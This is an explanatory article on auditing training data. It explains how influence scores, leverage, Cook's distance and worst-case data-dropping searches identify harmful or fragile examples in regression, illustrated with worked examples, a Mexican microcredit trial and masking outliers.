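# Finding harmful training examples in regression models, and cleaning the data used to align language models

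## What makes a training example harmful, and what a data audit does

A regression model predicts a number from other information, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or the length of a hospital stay from a patient's records. It learns from training examples, which are rows of data that each contain some inputs and a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Recorded answers can differ from the true values, and a few bad rows can spoil the model's predictions even for cases whose own data is correct. In a data audit, an auditor tries to find such rows by scoring the training examples, flagging some of them and checking the flags. The auditor then deletes, corrects or reduces the weight of the rows that turn out to be bad.

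Much of the thinking behind data audits comes from least squares, the standard way to fit a regression model. Least squares picks the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the recorded label minus the model's prediction. Because the residuals are squared, one residual of 10 adds as much to the sum as a hundred residuals of 1, and the fit will move a long way to reduce it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that a single outlier can shift the parameters of a least-squares model by any amount. In their illustration, the data follow the line y = 2x except for one outlier at x = 5 and y = 1.2, which turns the fitted line almost perpendicular to y = 2x.

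A flexible model can reproduce the mistakes in its training labels, so small residuals on the training examples do not prove that the model is good. Analysts therefore hold some examples out of training and measure the error on them. Trusted examples used this way are called reference data, though many papers call them a validation set or a calibration set.

### Harm depends on the reference data

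A training example is harmful if removing it lowers the model's error on specified reference data. To test this, one trains the model with and without the example and compares the two errors on that data.

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, y = wx, to four training examples with input x and label y, (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 8). Least squares gives w = Σxy / Σx² = 46/30, or about 1.533. Without (4, 8), the slope is 14/14 = 1. If the reference data consist of one point, (5, 5), the full fit predicts 7.67 there, a squared error of 7.11, and the fit without (4, 8) predicts 5, with no error. So (4, 8) is harmful for this reference point. If the reference point is (5, 10) instead, removing (4, 8) raises the squared error from 5.44 to 25, so the example is helpful.

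| Example removed | Slope | Squared error on (5, 5) | Squared error on (5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.533 | 7.11 | 5.44 |
| (1, 1) | 1.552 | 7.61 | 5.02 |
| (2, 2) | 1.615 | 9.47 | 3.70 |
| (3, 3) | 1.762 | 14.51 | 1.42 |
| (4, 8) | 1.000 | 0.00 | 25.00 |

The other rows of the table are also counterintuitive. When (5, 10) is the reference point, (4, 8) is the only helpful training example and the other three are harmful. When the two reference points are mixed, (4, 8) is harmful if fewer than about 27% of them are (5, 10), and helpful above that. Someone therefore has to decide which cases the model is for before calling a training example harmful.

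A training example's influence is the change in a model, or in one of its outputs, that follows from removing or reweighting the example. The change can be for better or worse, so influence is a broader concept than harm. Sign conventions differ, which often causes confusion. Hammoudeh and Lowd call influence positive when the example improves the chosen measure of quality, while *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) gives positive values to harmful examples. Influence is also specific to a training run. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that it can change with the model's architecture, the training algorithm, the rest of the training set and even the random seed.

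### Wrong, unusual, rare and planted examples

The arithmetic above is the same whether or not (4, 8) is a mistake. A clerk may have typed 8 for 4, or the label may be right and the relationship may steepen after x = 3. An auditor therefore needs to distinguish several kinds of example.

A label error is a recorded label that differs from the true value. Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model*, trace wrong numbers to imperfect sensors, faulty conversions of some of the values, slips in data entry and badly trained annotators. A label error need not do much harm. Penn State's *Influential Points*, a lesson from a statistics course, starts from 20 points close to a line of slope 5.117 and adds one more point in three different places:

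| Added point | What is unusual about it | Slope with the point |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 40) | Label far above the trend, ordinary input | 5.037 |
| (14, 68) | Extreme input, label close to the trend | 4.927 |
| (13, 15) | Extreme input, label far below the trend | 3.320 |

The point at (4, 40) is an outlier by the lesson's definition, because its label does not follow the trend of the others. An auditor would want to correct it if it were a typing error, but it barely changes the fitted line. It does more than triple the estimated error variance, from 6.72 to 22.19, which widens every confidence interval. The point at (14, 68) has high leverage, meaning that its inputs allow it to affect the fit strongly, but it changes the line little because it roughly follows the trend of the other points. Only the point at (13, 15) is an outlier with high leverage, and adding this one point to the other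 20 reduces the slope by a third.

Deleting every unusual example would be a mistake, because some of them improve the model. SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance* explains the distinction that the statisticians Rousseeuw and Van Zomeren draw between good and bad leverage points. Good leverage points lie close to the regression plane and make the estimated coefficients more precise, while bad ones lie far from it and make them less precise.

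Some examples look bad but are only rare. OpenIntro's *Types of outliers in linear regression* (2022) warns students against removing outliers without a very good reason. Its example is a financial firm that ignores the largest market swings and soon goes bankrupt, because those swings were real and the firm's model has to handle future ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) makes a related argument about classification. Many datasets contain a long tail of small subgroups, some with a single member in the training data. When a mislabelled example belongs to a well-populated subgroup, similar examples show the correct label, so memorising the wrong one can only hurt. When an example is the only member of its subgroup, the learner has nothing to compare it with and cannot tell whether it is a mistake or the only available evidence about that subgroup.

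An example with a correct label can still be harmful. *TRIAGE* (Seedat, Qian and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a house that sold for an extremely high price because of a feature that is rare in the data. The price is correct, but a model trained on it may overestimate the prices of similar houses that lack the feature.

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe planted examples, or "poison" instances, which an attacker inserts to manipulate particular predictions of the finished model. Average error on the reference data may be a poor guide to these examples, because an attack on a handful of predictions barely changes the average unless the reference data include the targets.

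A training example can be harmful without being mislabeled. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* flips some training labels on purpose, then finds the ten most harmful training examples for a misclassified test case. On handwritten digits, all ten had flipped labels. In a second test on scans, only three did, and the rest included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. Since 20% of the labels were flipped, chance alone would give about two. The paper counts three as more than chance, but the difference is so small that, for that one test case, the list is little help in finding wrong labels.

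### Score, flag, check, act

An audit begins by scoring every training example, and the simplest score is the size of the residual. Its weakness is that an odd example can pull the line towards itself, which shrinks its own residual and inflates its neighbour's. In the four-point example, (4, 8) has a residual of 4 from the line fitted without it, but only 1.87 in the full fit. Its neighbour (3, 3) has a residual of −1.60 in the full fit, although it lies exactly on the line through the other two points. Penn State has a more realistic case in data on the height and foot length of 33 male students, one of whom is 84 inches tall with a 27 cm foot. His foot is 3.5 cm shorter than predicted when the line is fitted with him and 5.5 cm shorter when it is fitted without him.

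Zhou and colleagues therefore insist on out-of-sample residuals. They split the data into several parts, fit the model on all parts but one, predict the part left out, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. They explain that even then, a large residual has three possible causes. The label may be wrong. The model may be unreliable in that region of the inputs because it was trained on few similar examples. Or the outcome may vary widely among cases with identical inputs, so a label far from the prediction is not unusual.

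Scoring examples by influence addresses harm more directly, but done literally, it requires refitting the model once per example. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* calculates that this would take almost three years for a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 examples. For least squares, exact formulas give the result of each removal without refitting, and approximations exist for larger models.

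The auditor then has to choose a cut-off in the ranking. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compare scores for classification by letting each method flag exactly as many examples as there are wrong labels. This makes the comparison fair, but outside a benchmark nobody knows that number. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong, a range too wide for setting a threshold. Fixed cut-offs flag something in almost any dataset. In Penn State's data on 112 hospitals, five have residuals beyond the usual limit of about two standard deviations, which is roughly what one would expect if nothing were wrong. The auditor can't rely on a single best score either, because Pickler and colleagues found no method that won in every setting,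 though one combination came near the top throughout.

A flagged example isn't necessarily harmful, and there are two ways to check. One is to compare it with the original form or instrument, or get a second opinion. *Influential Instances* advises starting with the most influential examples, because errors in those affect the predictions most. The other way is to retrain without the flagged examples and measure the error on reference data, ideally comparing the result with a control that removes the same number of examples at random. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) ran this comparison for classifiers. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 settings with wrong labels, by 11.6 percentage points on average. Random removal changed accuracy by no more than two points, so the improvement wasn't simply due to a smaller training set.

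Going back to the source shows whether the label is wrong, and retraining shows whether the example is harmful. Retraining can mislead if the reference data are faulty. Pickler and colleagues note that when these data share a bias with the training labels, the assessment has the same bias. Measuring error only on the data left after cleaning can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues observe that the fit on the remaining data keeps improving as more examples are removed, because the hardest ones to predict have been removed. They score each round of removal on the whole dataset, including the erroneous examples.

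How to handle a confirmed flag depends on its cause. Penn State advises correcting data-entry errors and deleting points that do not belong to the population under study or whose measurements were invalid, but never deleting a point merely because it does not fit the model. Sometimes the model needs changing, because it lacks an important input or fits a straight line to a curved relationship. When in doubt, the analyst should run the analysis with and without the point and report both results.

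Song and colleagues describe over-cleaning, in which filters remove many correctly labelled examples along with the bad ones, as a persistent weakness of data cleaning. Pickler and colleagues are less concerned. They cite work in which removal helped despite imperfect detection, because the damage from wrong labels often outweighs the benefit of having more data. Both can be right, depending on the size of the dataset. A collection of 50,000 images can lose a few hundred good ones with little effect, but in a table of 21 rows, or a subgroup with two members, one wrong deletion may do more harm than the error it was meant to fix.

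### Why regression is harder to audit than classification

Several of the results above, and most research on bad labels, come from classification, where a model assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier usually gives a probability for each category. If a photograph is labeled "cat" and the model gives "cat" a probability of 2%, the prediction clearly conflicts with the label, and the probability measures that conflict on the same scale for every photograph.

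Most regression models output a single number. If a model predicts 280,000 for a house recorded at 300,000, the residual is 20,000, but the auditor can't tell from the output whether that is unusual for such houses. Seedat and colleagues reviewed the established classification methods. Some need the probabilities of the labels, one needs the raw scores behind those probabilities, and one counts how often the predicted category changes during training. Ordinary regression has none of these. Methods based on gradients (the derivatives of the model's error with respect to its parameters) carry over only to models that have such derivatives, which excludes widely used tree-based models such as XGBoost. Methods that use the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, carry over to any model. But the squared loss is the same for a label 20,000 too high and one 20,000 too low, even though the two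 push the predictions in opposite directions.

The auditor also has to decide how large a discrepancy counts as an error, because a measured number, unlike a category label, is nearly always slightly off. Guo, Wang and Yi (2026) argue in *Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels* that small and large errors should be treated in opposite ways. The model should stay sensitive to the value of a slightly wrong label, which still carries information. A wildly wrong label should stop influencing the fit, although the rough ordering of the examples may still be worth learning from.

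Song and colleagues are more optimistic about the gap, and write that many robust methods for classification extend to regression with simple modification. They are discussing methods for training a model to tolerate bad labels, where changing the loss function may be enough. Finding the bad labels is a different task, and a score based on class probabilities can't be computed for a model that doesn't output them.

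### When the label is a human judgement

The same questions have come up again for language models, because developers train them partly on human judgements. Typically, a person reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to score responses numerically. Each label is an opinion, and often there is no true value to check it against. A label can still be an accidental mistake, but it can also reflect carelessness, a preference for long answers or a sincere minority view.

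*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) applies the split into helpful and harmful examples directly to preference data. It speculates that the harmful examples are those that go against the consensus in the rest of the training data. If so, a harm score will tend to pick out both careless annotators and thoughtful dissenters. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) meets a similar difficulty in recognising how engaged people are from recorded clips. It ranks people by how badly the trained model fits their clips, but cautions that a poor fit does not make a person's data wrong, because the clips may be ambiguous or the person may be unlike most of the others.

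## A microcredit trial whose result depends on fifteen households

Microcredit means lending small sums to poor households, often so that they can start or expand a business. In 2015 the economists Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman published a large randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico, run with the lender Compartamos Banco. Randomly chosen communities received greater access to loans, and the rest served as a control group. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) reanalysed the trial's data on 16,561 households. They regressed each household's business profit, measured in dollars per two weeks and adjusted for local prices, on a treatment variable equal to 1 for households in the treatment group and 0 for those in the control group.

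With a single yes-or-no input and an intercept, least squares compares two averages. The intercept is the average profit in the control group, and the coefficient on treatment is the treatment group's average minus the control group's. Here the coefficient was −4.55 dollars, with a standard error of 5.88. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to the next, and researchers usually call an estimate statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This one is 0.77 standard errors below zero, so the trial found no clear effect on profit. In a talk on the same work, *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Giordano, Meager and Broderick (2022) give the policy implication as disinvesting from microcredit.

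Broderick, Giordano and Meager then looked for small groups of households whose removal would change the conclusion:

| Households dropped | Estimated effect | Standard error | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4.55 | 5.88 | No |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.19 | No |
| 14 | −10.96 | 5.57 | Yes |
| 15 | 7.03 | 2.55 | Yes |

Dropping one household changes the sign of the estimated effect on profit. Dropping 15, less than 0.1% of the sample, produces a significant gain, while dropping a different group of 14 produces a significant loss. Neither result is evidence about microcredit, because the households were chosen to produce it. Much of the gain's significance also comes from the smaller standard error. With the original standard error of 5.88, an effect of 7.03 would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

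### How far one example moves the fit

Finding such households without refitting the model thousands of times requires a formula for the effect of removing an example. The simplest case is the line through the origin from the four-point example. Its least-squares slope is Σxy / Σx², and at that slope the products of input and residual, x·r, sum to zero.

Suppose example i has a weight that we can turn down from 1, its normal value, to 0, which deletes it. The derivative of the slope with respect to this weight, taken at 1, is xᵢrᵢ / Σx². If the slope kept changing at this rate all the way down to 0, deleting the example would lower it by

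first-order influence = xᵢrᵢ / Σx².

The rate does not stay constant, but the exact effect is almost as easy to find. Since all the products x·r add up to zero, those of the remaining examples add up to −xᵢrᵢ. The new slope has to bring this sum back to zero, and only the remaining examples, whose squared inputs add up to Σx² − xᵢ², can contribute. The slope therefore falls by xᵢrᵢ / (Σx² − xᵢ²). The leverage of example i on this line is hᵢ = xᵢ² / Σx², so we can also write

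exact influence = (xᵢrᵢ / Σx²) / (1 − hᵢ).

For the point (4, 8), the residual is 1.867 and Σx² is 30, so the first-order influence is 4 × 1.867 / 30 = 0.249. The leverage is 16/30 = 0.533, and dividing 0.249 by 1 − 0.533 = 0.467 gives an exact influence of 0.533, which equals the leverage only by coincidence. This agrees with the refit, in which the slope fell from 1.533 to 1.000. Removing any of the other three points raises the slope, so their influence is negative.

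| Example | Residual | Leverage | First-order influence | Exact influence | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.533 | 0.033 | −0.018 | −0.018 | 0.004 |
| (2, 2) | −1.067 | 0.133 | −0.071 | −0.082 | 0.081 |
| (3, 3) | −1.600 | 0.300 | −0.160 | −0.229 | 0.630 |
| (4, 8) | 1.867 | 0.533 | 0.249 | 0.533 | 3.429 |

The first-order formula is accurate for (1, 1), which has little leverage, but misses more than half of the effect of (4, 8), because including (4, 8) in the fit shrinks its residual. Dividing that residual, 1.867, by one minus the point's leverage (1 − 0.533) gives its out-of-sample residual of 4 without a second fit.

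*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives the same formula for any number of inputs, (X′X)⁻¹xᵢrᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where X is the table of inputs with one row per example, and extends it to groups of examples. For a line through the origin, the exact influence of a group is the sum of x·r over the group divided by the sum of x² over the remaining examples. Dropping (3, 3) and (4, 8) together therefore lowers the slope by (−4.8 + 7.467) / 5, or 0.533. Adding their first-order influences gives only 0.089, because the first-order formula divides by all 30 units of squared input, including the 25 that come from these two points.

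The last column of the table shows Cook's distance, a classical measure of how much a fit depends on one example. *Influential Instances* defines it as the sum of the squared changes in all the model's predictions when the example is removed, divided by the number of inputs times the mean squared error. In the four-point case, the predictions change by 0.533 times each input, and the squares of these changes add up to 8.53. Dividing by the mean squared error of 2.49 (the squared residuals divided by 3, for four points and one fitted parameter) gives 3.43. Cook's distance is useful for a first look at a dataset, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether an example raises or lowers an estimate. Finding the households that keep an estimate below zero requires the signed change in that coefficient, which statisticians call DFBETA.

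In the Mexican trial, each household's leverage is one divided by the size of its group. If the two groups are about equal, that is roughly 1/8,000, so the first-order formula should be nearly exact for a single household. The most influential household has a score of 4.95 in absolute value, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the estimate from −4.55 to 0.40. Refitting without that household gives 0.398.

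The score also shows how unusual this household is. For a difference between two averages, a household's score is its residual, the gap between its profit and its group's average, divided by the number of households in the group. With about 8,280 households in each group, a score of 4.95 implies that this household's two-week profit was around 41,000 dollars away from the average. The household was either in the treatment group and made an enormous loss, or in the control group and made an enormous profit.

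### The search for an influential group

Finding the worst group of 15 with certainty would require rerunning the analysis without each possible group of 15. Broderick, Giordano and Meager consider a much smaller case, a dataset of 400 examples, which contains over a billion groups of four. If the analysis takes one second, rerunning it without each of those groups would take more than 33 years. The Mexican data contain about 10⁵¹ groups of 15.

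Broderick and colleagues replace this search with one that runs in a fraction of a second on the Mexican data:

1. Choose a quantity and the change that would overturn the conclusion. To change the sign in Mexico, the estimate has to rise by 4.55. To get a significant positive effect, the lower end of the confidence interval has to rise above zero, which is a rise of about 16.1.
2. Score every example with the derivative of that quantity with respect to the example's weight. If the quantity includes the standard error, so does the score.
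3. Sort the examples, starting with the one whose removal would push the quantity furthest in the chosen direction.
4. Add up the largest scores until the total reaches the required change. The examples counted so far are the proposed group.
5. Drop the group and refit the model.

They call the change predicted in step 4 the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, or AMIP. Calculating it requires fitting the model once, quickly scoring each example and sorting the scores. Their software also handles many other models, computing the scores with influence functions, which statisticians use to approximate the effect of deleting an example.

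The refit in the last step tests the prediction directly. If removing the group changes the conclusion, the conclusion depends on that group, however crude the approximation that found it. A refit that leaves the conclusion unchanged proves less, because removing another group of the same size might still change it. The refits produced the predicted reversals in all the regressions of profit on access to microcredit. The predictions were less reliable for a more complex model of the same data, where removing a group chosen to lower one of the variance parameters raised it instead.

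Adding up separate scores works best when the group is small. In a simulated regression, Broderick and colleagues found the approximation very good for groups of up to about 2.5% of the data. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene-expression data, explains that the scores are derivatives at the original weights, so they become less reliable as more weights go to zero. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines how the additive search can also fail in simple regressions.

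### Why so few households are enough

One household in the Mexican sample of 16,561 accounts for about 70% of the trial's measured uncertainty. In Broderick and colleagues' framework, the squared standard error of an estimate is the sum of the squared influence scores. It is 34.6 in the full sample, and the most influential household contributes 4.95², or 24.5, of that. Removing that household lowers the squared standard error to 10.2.

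One household's squared score can't exceed the sum of all the squared scores, so to a first approximation, removing that household can't move the estimate by more than one standard error. The Mexican estimate was 0.77 standard errors from zero, and removing a single household moved it by 0.84, enough to change its sign. If the estimate had been two standard errors from zero, removing any one household would not have changed its sign under this approximation.

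For larger groups, the AMIP is the product of two factors, called noise and shape. The noise is the standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the number of examples, so it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. In a simple regression, it is roughly the spread of the residuals divided by the spread of the inputs. The shape depends mainly on the share of examples dropped. It equals 0.0266 when that share is 1% and the scores follow a normal distribution. A conclusion is fragile if the change needed to overturn it, called the signal, is smaller than the noise times the shape.

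The standard error is the noise divided by √N, so dropping the worst 1% of examples moves an estimate by √N × 0.0266 standard errors. That is about 0.3 standard errors with 100 examples, 3.4 with 16,561 and 27 with a million. A larger sample shrinks the standard error, but dropping the worst 1% can still move the estimate by the same number of dollars.

It follows that every non-significant result becomes fragile once the sample is large enough. An estimate within 1.96 standard errors of zero has to move by at most another 1.96 to become significant in one direction or the other. With normally distributed scores, dropping 1% achieves this in samples larger than about 5,400. The Mexican trial was the largest of seven microcredit trials that Broderick and colleagues examined, none of which found a significant effect on profit, and it was also the easiest to overturn:

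| Trial | Estimated effect (standard error) | Dropped to change the sign | Dropped for a significant opposite result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 37.53 (19.78) | 14 (1.17%) | 40 (3.35%) |
| Ethiopia | 7.29 (7.89) | 1 (0.03%) | 66 (2.12%) |
| India | 16.72 (11.83) | 6 (0.09%) | 32 (0.47%) |
| Mexico | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 15 (0.09%) |
| Mongolia | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 (1.66%) | 38 (3.95%) |
| Morocco | 17.54 (11.40) | 11 (0.20%) | 30 (0.55%) |
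| Philippines | 66.56 (78.13) | 9 (0.81%) | 58 (5.21%) |

Mongolia had the smallest sample, about 1,000 households, yet changing the sign there takes the largest share of the data.

Household profits have many outliers, which make an analysis more fragile by increasing the noise. But an analysis can be fragile without outliers. Broderick and colleagues simulated regressions with 5,000 examples, normally distributed inputs and errors, and a model that was exactly right. When the errors were large relative to the spread of the inputs, dropping less than 1% of the examples was enough to change the sign of the estimate.

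Removing outliers in advance may not help either. Researchers studying Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, excluded non-poor households with very high consumption before estimating how the programme affected recipients' non-poor neighbours. The effect was significant in the two later survey rounds, but in each of them, dropping three more households was enough to remove the significance.

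### Would any result fall if one dropped the right points?

One objection is that this test is unfair, because anyone who can choose which data to delete can overturn almost any finding, and real samples do not lose exactly the 15 households that matter most.

The first half of the objection is wrong if only a few observations can be deleted. In the last survey round of the Progresa study, reversing the sign of the effect on poor households requires removing 697 observations, or 6.6% of the data, and making the reversed effect significant requires removing 9.4%. The method therefore distinguishes some findings from others, and it can do so even when the usual significance tests cannot. In an Oregon study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, most of the estimated health benefits had p-values well below 0.01, yet removing around 0.5% of the sample was typically enough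 to reverse their sign.

Broderick and colleagues reply that real samples differ from the population of interest in non-random ways. Surveyors fail to find some people, others refuse to answer, and some answers get lost or garbled in processing. Even a perfect sample describes only the place and time of the study, while a policy will apply elsewhere or later. They argue that a conclusion that depends on 0.1% of the data may not hold in a slightly different population. They want researchers to report this fragility alongside the standard error and to generalise more cautiously, but they do not say that the original analysis is invalid, and they advise against discarding a fragile result.

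*Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation and P-hacking* (2021) describes how dropping data can also expose p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. If there is no real effect, such a result will usually be just past the threshold of 1.96 standard errors, however large the sample. In a sample as large as Mexico's, an estimate would have to start about 5.4 standard errors from zero to stay significant without the worst 1% of the data, assuming normally distributed scores. P-hacked results in large samples will therefore usually lose significance when that 1% is dropped.

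The reply is convincing about generalisation, but less so about a null result such as Mexico's. Every non-significant estimate becomes fragile in a large enough sample, so finding a group that overturns one means little. The group's size is more informative, but it has to be compared with a baseline, because the most influential group in any dataset is extreme by construction.

Konrad and Kuschnig test whether a suspected group's influence on a linear regression exceeds what sampling variation alone would produce. They set the group aside, split the rest of the data into blocks and use the largest influence in each block to estimate how large the maximum influence would be by chance. Very large influence can arise by chance when the group has a fixed size and the inputs or residuals are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

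The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is suspicious by this standard. In data on law students, dropping 77 people changes one coefficient from −0.041 to a significant 0.112, which is within the expected range. Dropping a different group of 17 changes it only to −0.022, but that change is excessive, with a p-value of 0.019. Konrad and Kuschnig's applications do not include the Mexican trial, so we don't know whether its most influential household would fail their test. The test also assumes that the inputs and residuals are independent, which may not hold in every dataset.

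### Influential households need not be harmful

Even excessive influence doesn't show that a record is wrong. Konrad and Kuschnig find excessive influence in measurements of 1,295 sparrows, where head length has almost no relationship with the length of the tarsus, a leg bone. Removing one bird raises the slope from 0.011 to 0.219 and makes it clearly significant. That bird's record probably contains a data entry mistake, since its two measurements would both be normal if they were swapped.

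Konrad and Kuschnig also find excessive influence in a study of why rugged terrain seems to help African economies while hindering others. Much of the evidence comes from the Seychelles, and by their test there is practically no chance that sampling variation would give one country so much influence. They are concerned that the study doesn't account for the size of countries, since the Seychelles are very small. Nobody suspects a typing error, so the remedy may be to add an input for country size to the regression, rather than to correct a record as with the sparrow.

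The 15 Mexican households could be of either kind, or neither. Broderick and colleagues stress that a result can be fragile without gross errors or a badly specified model, and Meager's earlier work on the seven trials documented that household profits are heavy-tailed. A few families may really have made or lost very large sums. Suppose one household in 8,000 really earns 40,000 dollars more than the others. It adds 5 dollars to the average, which is more than the whole estimated effect in Mexico. That household is highly influential and its label is correct, so deleting it would make the average wrong by 5 dollars.

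The search for influential groups uses no reference data, so it can't show that these households are harmful. It measures how much the estimates with and without them differ, but not which is closer to the truth. The other six trials can't show this either, because they took place in different countries and most of their estimates change sign when a few households are dropped. A second survey of the same Mexican population would be a better reference, though it would have to be very large because profits are so heavy-tailed.

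Part of the difficulty comes from choosing to estimate the average. Broderick and colleagues point out that if microcredit made one person wealthy and left everyone else destitute, average profit could rise even though the programme had failed. Someone who cares about the typical household should therefore estimate something like the median, instead of deleting rich households until the average looks typical. Konrad and Kuschnig also advise against trimming extreme values to fit the rest of the data. For the Mexican trial, the list of 15 households is most useful for deciding which survey forms to check first.

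## Groups of outliers that hide one another

The search that found the 15 Mexican households scores each household separately and adds up the scores. This can fail when several outliers lie close together, because deleting one of them changes little while the others keep the fitted line in place. Statisticians call this masking. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Jenny Huang, Broderick and three colleagues built three datasets to test this search and other methods. Each has 1,000 ordinary points and a few distant ones, which make up less than 1% of the data but determine the sign of the slope.

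| Dataset | Ordinary points | Distant points | Slope with all points | Slope without the distant points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outlier | Scattered around a line of slope −1 | One at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Two populations | Scattered around a line of slope −1 | Ten around (25, 15) | 0.52 | −0.99 |
| Narrow inputs | Inputs almost constant, labels unrelated to them | Ten around (−1, −9) | 7.40 | −1.04 |

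The paper's detailed tables list the full slopes of the last two datasets as 0.59 and 8.45. The lower figures match the paper's fits without an intercept, and the difference doesn't change the sign of any slope.

Huang and colleagues tested whether seven methods could reverse the sign of the slope by dropping no more points than there are distant ones. Two methods add up scores calculated separately for each point, using either the first-order scores from the microcredit analysis or the exact effect of deleting that point alone. Two greedy methods delete the point with the largest score, refit the model, score the remaining points again and repeat. The other three, which are optimisation programs, give each point a weight and search for the smallest reduction in total weight that brings the slope to zero. NetApprox, by Moitra and Rohatgi, solves this problem for a grid of candidate models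 and allows fractional weights. FH-Gurobi, which Freund and Hopkins (2023) introduced in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, passes the problem to a commercial solver and allows only weights of 0 and 1. A "warm-started" version solves the fractional problem first and starts from that answer.

| Method | One outlier | Two populations | Narrow inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding first-order scores | Fails | Fails | Fails |
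| Adding exact scores | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Greedy, first-order scores | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Greedy, exact scores | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| NetApprox | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| FH-Gurobi | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| FH-Gurobi, warm-started | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

FH-Gurobi without the warm start did include the distant points in its groups, but it added 62, 112 and 991 ordinary ones.

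### How a point can turn the line and still score almost zero

The first-order score is a point's input times its residual, divided by the sum of the squared inputs. In the one-outlier data, the ordinary points contribute about 1,000 to that sum and the outlier contributes 10¹². The outlier pulls the line so close to itself that its residual is only 0.002. Its score is therefore 1,000,000 × 0.002 / 10¹², or two billionths.

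Dividing by one minus the leverage, here about one billionth (1,000/10¹²), gives the exact influence of 2, which is the true change in the slope, from 1 to −1. Moving the outlier further away makes the first-order score worse:

| Position of the outlier | Its first-order score | Its exact influence | Largest first-order score of an ordinary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 0.172 | 0.19 | 0.0034 |
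| (100, 100) | 0.164 | 1.85 | 0.00011 |
| (10,000, 10,000) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.03 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| (1,000,000, 1,000,000) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.03 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the last row, an ordinary point scores higher than the outlier, so the first-order search deletes the ordinary point instead. This happens because the model has an intercept, which makes the score depend on each input's distance from the average input, and the outlier raises that average to about 1,000. An ordinary point near zero is then about 1,000 units from the average, and with a residual of 7.65 it scores 1,000 × 7.65 / 10¹², nearly four times as much as the outlier. When Huang and colleagues left out the intercept, the first-order search chose the outlier, although it still predicted that deleting it would leave the slope at 1.000.

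### Why two influential points can each look harmless

Exact scores solve the problem of a single outlier, but not of a pair. Suppose three ordinary points lie at (1, −1), (2, −2) and (3, −3), and two outliers both lie at (100, 100). The least-squares line through the origin has a slope of 0.9986. Removing one outlier lowers the slope only to 0.9972, because the other outlier keeps the line close to it. Removing both lowers it to −1. The sum of the two exact scores predicts a fall of 0.0028, but the actual fall is almost 2.

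Huang and colleagues prove that this gets worse as the two points move away together. The sum of their separate effects shrinks to zero, while the effect of deleting both approaches the full difference between the outliers' slope and that of the other points. They also show that only points with high leverage can interfere with each other this much, because the effect of one point's label on the prediction for another can't exceed the square root of the product of their leverages.

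Greedy removal handles this pair. Deleting any ordinary point would raise the slope, so a greedy search for a lower slope removes one of the outliers first, even though this lowers the slope by only 0.0014. After the refit, the other outlier has no point near it, and its exact influence jumps to almost 2.

In the two-population data, the ten distant points account for about 96% of the sum of squared inputs, so the first-order formula understates their joint effect by a factor of about 26. Both additive methods selected eight of the distant points and two ordinary ones. They predicted a slope of about 0.46, but the refit gave 0.28. In the narrow-input data, they again selected a mixture, and the slope remained at 5.38.

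After finding the distant points, the analyst still has to decide what to do with them. In the two-population data, the ten points also follow a line of slope −1, but 40 units higher, so adding an input that marks each point's population would recover the right slope without deleting anything. In the narrow-input data, neither slope is very reliable. The ordinary points' inputs vary so little that the standard error of their slope is about 1, so the estimate of −1.04 is no evidence of a downward trend. Deleting the ten distant points removes about nine tenths of the information about the slope.

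### Tests on cells, houses and sparrows

Huang and colleagues also ran the seven methods on real data, allowing each to drop up to 1% of the examples.

The largest dataset records gene activity in 65,539 cells from the mouse visual cortex. A regression of one gene, Gad1, on another, Vip, has a slope of 0.536, and removing 172 cells changes it to −0.003. The additive methods were allowed to drop 656 cells but only lowered the slope to 0.355. The 172 cells are only 0.26% of the sample, but Vip is zero in 99.5% of the cells, so only about 330 cells have any Vip activity from which to estimate a slope.

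In a sample of 340 house sales from Ames, Iowa, each extra square foot of swimming pool is associated with a price increase of 208 dollars. Removing three of the houses changes the figure to −7 dollars. Adding up first-order scores selects a different three, and removing those changes the figure to 40 dollars.

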